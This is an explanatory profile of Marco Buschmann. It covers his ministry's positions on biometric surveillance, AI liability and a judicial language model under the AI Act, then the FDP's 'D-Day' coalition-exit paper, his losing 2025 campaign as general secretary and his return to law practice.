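In its 2021 agreement, the traffic-light coalition rejected biometric recognition, such as facial recognition, in public spaces and the use of biometric data for surveillance. The civil rights group Humanistische Union later reminded the coalition of this position.

In the negotiations on the AI Act, the government took a softer position. It wanted to ban live identification, in which software checks people's faces against a list as they walk past a camera, but said European law should not rule out identification after the event, for instance when police evaluate evidence. Basic Thinking (2023), a German technology site, called this a breach of the coalition agreement. That is fair if the agreement ruled out every use of the technology. But the government could have left the option open to other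 countries and still banned it at home, so whether it broke the agreement depended on what it would do in Germany.

The final act allows police to use live identification only for a limited time and place, and for a few purposes, including finding victims of kidnapping or human trafficking, averting a specific terrorist threat and tracing suspects in certain serious crimes. Identification after the event counts as high-risk but remains legal. Critics cited in a 2026 Bundestag paper say that the exceptions largely cancel out the ban. They also object that the act does not clearly distinguish "live" from "after the event", and that it requires no approval when police first identify a suspect from recordings.

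At home, the coalition still opposed such methods in the first half of 2024. It did not want to use the remaining loopholes, according to *Data protection amendment*, heise online's report from a Bundestag hearing on data protection law. Speakers from two civil rights groups called for an explicit German ban, and Eike Richter, who teaches constitutional law at Hamburg's police academy, saw no constitutional obstacle to one. He said German police may not use the technology without a law permitting it, but thought this rule had little effect in practice. Police in Saxony had been using a secret surveillance system that became widely known only after questions in the state parliament.

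The government's bill did not contain a ban. After the Solingen attack that August, Buschmann accepted a security package that included matching faces against images from the internet. This was the kind of later identification that Germany had wanted to keep legal, not live surveillance in public places. The next government's plans go further in some respects. They would let investigators look for witnesses as well as suspects, according to AlgorithmWatch (2026), and let the asylum authority use face matching to identify people without a valid passport.

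### Who pays when AI causes harm?

The AI Act does not give people a right to compensation, so in September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on liability. In Germany, the justice ministry is responsible for liability law.

*Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), a paper by the German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, explains that under German law, people harmed by someone's use of AI usually have to prove that the user was careless. This can be difficult when nobody outside the company knows how the system reached its result. The first proposal, in the European Commission's *Richtlinie über KI-Haftung* (2022), would have made proof easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken a relevant duty, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach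 caused the AI's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

The second proposal extended product liability to software, including AI. Under product liability, manufacturers must pay for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless.

Neither proposal would have made companies liable simply for using AI, without any fault or defect. The justice ministers of Germany's states welcomed this at their conference, the Justizministerkonferenz, based on a report by their working group, the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“. Their view doesn't show what Buschmann, the federal minister, thought, and neither he nor his ministry during his tenure appears to have commented publicly on either proposal.

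In December 2024, after Buschmann had left office, the Federation of German Industries urged the government to push for an end to the talks on the proposed AI liability directive, according to the Lobbyregister's *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie* (2024). The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU adopted the product liability directive on 23 October 2024, about two weeks before Buschmann left office. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Hubig's ministry took charge of the German bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). It would be the first comprehensive reform of German product liability law since 1989. Under the bill, a court deciding whether an AI system is defective must consider the effects of the system's ability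 to keep learning after it is sold. Manufacturers remain responsible for a product while they control it through updates, and can be liable if they fail to provide a necessary security update. Open-source software is exempt if its developers work outside any business.

Manufacturers still do not have to pay if nobody could have detected the defect given the state of science and technology at the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, since even developers often cannot predict how a model will behave. The bill also covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss suffered by private individuals, so a job applicant rejected by a biased program would get nothing under it. The AI liability directive might have helped in such a case, so its withdrawal left a gap.

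Existing law can sometimes fill the gap. The research service describes a case before the regional court in Kiel in which a platform had published false, AI-generated information that damaged a business. The court held that the operator was liable because it had deliberately used its own software to answer search queries, and the software was not trained well enough to recognise the error.

### A language model for the courts

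Buschmann was more outspoken about using AI in the courts. Germany's states run most of its courts, but the federal justice ministry provides money and expertise for digital projects that benefit the whole system. One of them is a language model for the judiciary, the *Generatives Sprachmodell der Justiz*. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia are developing it with the Technical University of Munich and the University of Cologne, according to the Bavarian state government.

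The model is supposed to answer questions about long documents and find relevant passages. It could also set out the parties' arguments in a structured form, summarise higher court rulings and suggest similar cases for judges to cite. Other projects in the same programme include a translation platform for at least 40 languages and a tool for handling large numbers of similar cases, with a focus on asylum proceedings.

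In his July 2023 interview, which the FDP reprinted, journalists asked Buschmann about this "kind of ChatGPT for the judiciary". They objected that the courts had much more basic problems, such as prosecutors' offices using incompatible file formats and staff having to print out documents and scan them back in. Buschmann did not dispute this. He said the federal government and the states were examining common IT standards, which he called a mammoth task. But he opposed putting off language AI just because it sounded utopian, and said this sort of procrastination had made the German state digitally backward. He argued that people who can book a streaming service within minutes expect the courts to be just as quick and convenient.

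He had made a similar case for digitisation in general that January, in another interview reprinted by the FDP. He said that digitisation is a process of change, not a matter of buying equipment, so officials must be willing to take controllable risks and admit mistakes. This is good advice for replacing paper files, but it is harder to apply to a model that summarises a case, because a judge who relies on the summary may never notice that it left out an argument, and one of the parties suffers for it. Buschmann did not discuss this problem in the July interview.

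The AI Act classes systems that help judges research or interpret facts and the law as high-risk, but not systems that do purely supporting tasks, such as removing names from judgments. Parts of the language model could fall under these strict rules, which Buschmann's ministry had helped to negotiate. After he left office, the federal government and the states presented a joint AI strategy for the courts. Saxony's justice minister, Constanze Geiert, saw enormous potential in the technology. The announcement, published by the Bavarian state government, also stated firmly that AI cannot replace human decisions in the courts.

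## Why did he leave office, and what has he done since?

Buschmann resigned as justice minister in November 2024 because the FDP was leaving the government after the coalition broke up over money, not because of a dispute within his own department.

### The budget dispute

The SPD and the Greens wanted to revive a shrinking economy with public investment, partly funded by borrowing. The FDP wanted lower taxes and less bureaucracy and defended the debt brake, a constitutional rule that tightly limits federal borrowing except in emergencies.

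At first the coalition avoided choosing between these approaches by moving €60 billion of unused pandemic credit into climate and infrastructure spending. In November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the budget that allowed this. From then on, according to an FDP spokesman in DW's *Germany* (2024), the party repeatedly discussed whether to stay in government.

The dispute escalated over the 2025 budget. In a paper at the start of November 2024, Finance Minister Christian Lindner called for tax cuts, the reversal of recent reforms and weaker climate targets. The SPD and the Greens took the paper as a provocation. When the coalition's leaders met on the evening of 6 November, Chancellor Scholz wanted to suspend the debt brake, citing the cost of supporting Ukraine. Lindner refused and proposed that the three parties call an early election together. Scholz rejected this and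 dismissed Lindner.

Buschmann announced his resignation the same night, and the education minister, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, also left. On 7 November Volker Wissing, the FDP's fourth minister, quit the party but stayed on as transport minister and took over the justice ministry as well. President Steinmeier formally dismissed the departing ministers that day. Das Parlament (2024), the Bundestag's weekly newspaper, described the mood at Lindner's dismissal as icy.

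Buschmann could have stayed, as Wissing did, but only by breaking with the party and with Lindner, on whom much of his career had depended. He would also have gained little, since the remaining government had no majority for contested bills. Scholz called a confidence vote in December and lost it, as he intended, which allowed an election to be held on 23 February 2025.

### The "D-Day" paper

On 16 November the newspapers *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that the FDP leadership had been planning its exit since a meeting in Potsdam in late September. According to *Die Zeit*, the party drew up an economic paper that it knew its partners could not accept. An FDP spokesman declined to comment on internal meetings but said the party had of course considered various scenarios. Two days later the general secretary, Bijan Djir-Sarai, denied on television that anyone had used the term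 "D-Day".

That denial lasted ten days. On 28 November, after the news service Table.Briefings reported on it, the party published an eight-page presentation, *D-Day Ablaufszenarien und Maßnahmen* ("D-Day scenarios and measures"). It covers when and how to leave the coalition and where to announce it. It gives the middle of the week of 4 November as the planned date, but raises the concern that the American election on 5 November would get in the way. The options it lists for the announcement include a press statement, a television interview, a newspaper article and a selfie video, the last because the coalition had begun with a selfie.

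The presentation also contains a finished statement for Lindner, which declares the differences over economic policy too deep for compromise and calls for new elections. A diagram divides the aftermath into four phases. The last, the "start of the open field battle", meant round-the-clock work on social media, press briefings and a membership campaign.

The passage on the party's own committees is more revealing than the military language that caused most of the outrage. Announcing the exit before the committees met would give the leadership the most control and the greatest surprise, but would annoy them. Consulting them first was "formally the right way", but risked leaks. A compromise was to announce a proposal, let the committees discuss it and then announce the decision. The paper described this as carrying little political risk for Lindner, so little resistance was evidently expected.

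According to *FDP paper* (2024), an agency report in The Swiss Times, the party said its federal managing director had first prepared the document on 24 October and that the published version dated from 5 November. The managing director was Carsten Reymann, who held the post Buschmann had held from 2014 to 2017. In his letter to party members, *Nachricht von FDP-Bundesgeschäftsführer Carsten Reymann an FDP-Mitglieder* (2024), Reymann described the document as a draft that only staff had discussed. He wrote that Djir-Sarai had disowned its vocabulary because the leadership did not know the paper.

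Matthias Miersch, the SPD's general secretary, said the FDP's leaders had misled the public more than once and called on Lindner to apologise. The SPD's co-leader Lars Klingbeil objected that the FDP had organised a battle against its own government. Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, a member of the FDP's executive, thought it right to examine ways of leaving the government, but The Swiss Times' *"D-Day" paper puts FDP leadership in need of explanation* (2024) quoted her as saying she found the tone incomprehensible.

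The FDP replied that preparing for a likely break was simply professional, and that the others had done the same. Reymann pointed out that the chancellery had three speeches ready for the evening of 6 November. Scholz had also admitted that he had considered dismissing Lindner that summer, when the two could not agree on the budget.

This is a reasonable defence of the planning, but it doesn't excuse the denial, which was false whether or not Djir-Sarai knew it. It is harder to tell whether the FDP was still negotiating in good faith. The paper doesn't settle this, because a statement written in case talks failed would be expected to say that compromise was impossible. The claim in *Die Zeit* about the economic paper is more damaging, if true. Lindner insisted that the FDP had wanted a change of policy, but he also said on 1 December, in a statement published by the FDP, that the party would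 have ended the coalition without one.

Djir-Sarai resigned on 29 November, a day after saying there was no reason to. He said he was taking political responsibility to protect his own credibility and the party's. Reymann resigned the same day.

### What did Buschmann know?

Buschmann almost certainly knew that the FDP was considering leaving the coalition. Reymann's letter says that the leaders of the party and the parliamentary group repeatedly discussed their options with the ministers that autumn. DW reports that Lindner and "several other" FDP ministers attended the Potsdam meeting. It does not name Buschmann, but there were only three other FDP ministers, so he was probably there.

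Someone could have known about these discussions without knowing about the paper. Djir-Sarai said that nobody in the leadership had known about the paper, and Lindner said in bluewin's *Lindner wants to examine himself* (2024) that he hadn't. Both had an obvious interest in saying so, but no published evidence seems to contradict them.

The document itself contains one possible clue, because it lists "MB", presumably Marco Buschmann, among the people assigned to phone influential supporters. It also lists "VW", which fits Wissing, who then refused to leave the government. A person could therefore be listed for a task without having agreed to it, and the initials prove nothing about what Buschmann had read.

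Buschmann does not seem to have said publicly whether he had seen the paper. When he presented himself as the new general secretary on 2 December, he defended the party's handling of the affair, praising the two resignations as a sign of integrity and asking in which other party this would have happened so quickly.

### General secretary in a losing campaign

The party confirmed on 1 December that Buschmann would replace Djir-Sarai as general secretary, the post responsible for leading the FDP's campaigns and speaking for it alongside the chair. Buschmann had held the equivalent post in North Rhine-Westphalia from 2012 to 2014, according to bluewin's *Buschmann to become new FDP General Secretary* (2024). He had less than three months to prepare for an election, and the party was polling at 3 to 4 percent, below the five-percent threshold.

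At his first press conference, he presented the election as a choice between economic revival and muddling through with subsidies, according to the FDP's *Liberales Denken wichtiger denn je* (2024). He said that growth in the 1980s had eased his family's money worries and allowed many people to move up in society. The party's line was that everything can be changed (*Alles lässt sich ändern*), and its main promise was relief from taxes, social contributions and bureaucracy.

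Asked in January how the FDP would pay for this, Buschmann pointed to savings that Lindner had proposed as finance minister and to €25 billion from abolishing inefficient climate subsidies. He told the *Schwäbische Zeitung*, in an interview reprinted by the FDP, that the party would phase in many of the measures and that the resulting growth would bring in more revenue each year, like compound interest. Phasing in the cuts would make the first budgets easier, but the rest of the argument depends on how much growth the cuts produce. Buschmann gave no estimate of that growth or of the package's total cost.

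Buschmann wanted the FDP to govern with the Christian Democrats. He argued that votes for the AfD would only keep the SPD or the Greens in power, because the Christian Democrats would then need one of them for a majority. His reasoning was sound, but his own plan had the same problem. The Christian Democrats were polling at around 30 percent, so even if the FDP had cleared the threshold to enter parliament, the two parties would have been well short of a majority.

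Buschmann was more willing to criticise the coalition than the FDP's part in it. He called the partners' treatment of each other undignified and complained that whenever their leaders reached an agreement, somebody lower down soon questioned it. In a second interview, with *Bild am Sonntag*, he admitted that all three parties had perhaps counted too much on a boom after the pandemic. But he also called Economy Minister Robert Habeck's record "spectacularly bad", although he had promised in December to campaign on solutions rather than put on a Punch and Judy show.

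The interviewers asked whether Lindner's unpopularity was a problem for a campaign built around him. Buschmann said it was not and predicted "a very good election result", according to the FDP's reprint of the interview. He also stood by his opposition to data retention. He said the authorities had received more than a hundred warnings about the man who attacked the Magdeburg Christmas market a month earlier, and had been overwhelmed by data rather than short of it.

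On 23 February the FDP won 4.3 percent, down from 11.5 percent in 2021, and lost all its seats. Buschmann left the Bundestag when the new parliament met in March. The party was already polling at 3 to 4 percent when the campaign began, so he can hardly bear the main blame for the defeat, but the recovery he had forecast did not come. It was the second time in twelve years that he had lost his seat because the FDP dropped out of parliament.

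He remained general secretary until the party congress in mid-May 2025, where delegates elected Christian Dürr to succeed Lindner as chair and Nicole Büttner, who runs an AI company, as general secretary. Some sources give February 2025 as the end of his term, and others give no end date. February is too early, because the FDP's *Kanzlerwahl mit Makel*, which reports his reaction to Friedrich Merz's election as chancellor on 6 May, still calls him general secretary.

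### Back to White & Case

On 1 February 2026 Buschmann rejoined White & Case, the law firm where he had started his career in 2007, this time in Berlin. He is a counsel, a senior lawyer who is not a partner. According to the firm's profile, he advises companies, investors and public bodies on mergers, joint ventures and reorganisations, with a focus on infrastructure, energy and technology.

Leaders League's *Dr. Marco Buschmann, former Federal Minister of Justice in Germany* (2026) quotes him as saying he had learned the transaction business there. Karsten Wöckener, who heads the firm in Germany, also valued Buschmann's "understanding of political contexts". Such understanding can matter a great deal in regulated industries, where a takeover may need approval from the authorities. Nothing published about the job suggests that Buschmann lobbies for clients.

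In April the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reported that he was also joining the advisory board of Acceederate, a regulatory technology firm. Such firms sell software that helps businesses comply with legal rules.

Under Germany's Federal Ministers Act, ministers must notify the government if they plan to take up work outside the public service within 18 months of leaving office. The government can forbid the work during that period, normally for no more than a year, if it would harm the public interest, for example because the new job concerns matters the minister dealt with in office. An advisory committee makes a recommendation, and the government must publish its decision.

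Buschmann left office on 7 November 2024, so the period ran until early May 2026. He joined White & Case after just under 15 months, so the rules applied to that job and would also have covered the advisory board seat if he took it up in April. His ministry had been responsible for company law and had helped to negotiate the AI Act, making some overlap with his new field likely. The government evidently did not forbid the move to White & Case, since he started on the planned date. Leaders League mentions no conditions, but a short notice might well leave them out.

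### The FDP under Kubicki

The party has not recovered since. In March 2026 it missed the threshold in two more state elections, in Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate. On 30 May the delegates replaced Dürr with Wolfgang Kubicki, a long-serving deputy leader, who beat Strack-Zimmermann by 390 votes to 259. That month the pollster Renate Köcher found in *Die Chancen der FDP* (2026) that the number of people who might vote for the party was growing again. But in November the FDP held a congress to attempt a fresh start after what Rhein-Zeitung's *Kubicki setzt auf FDP als Wirtschaftspartei* (2026) called painful defeats.

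On 29 November the party's executive unanimously dropped a rule against using AfD votes to pass the FDP's own proposals. The rule dated from 2020, when Thomas Kemmerich, an FDP politician, briefly became premier of Thuringia with the AfD's support. Kubicki said the change adapted the party's position to reality, according to tagesschau's *FDP-Vorstand kippt Brandmauer zur AfD bei Abstimmungen* (2026).

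The FDP still forbids agreements with extreme parties, according to Rundschau Online's *FDP kippt Brandmauer bei Abstimmungen* (2026), and in June Kubicki had ruled out any cooperation with the AfD. The distinction may be hard to maintain, because a group that needs AfD votes to win has a reason to write proposals the AfD will like, even if the two never talk to each other.

Buschmann does not appear to have commented publicly on this decision or on Kubicki's leadership. In the January 2025 campaign, he had urged people to vote conservative or liberal, "but not far-right". That advice to voters did not address what a liberal party should do when the AfD supports its motions.
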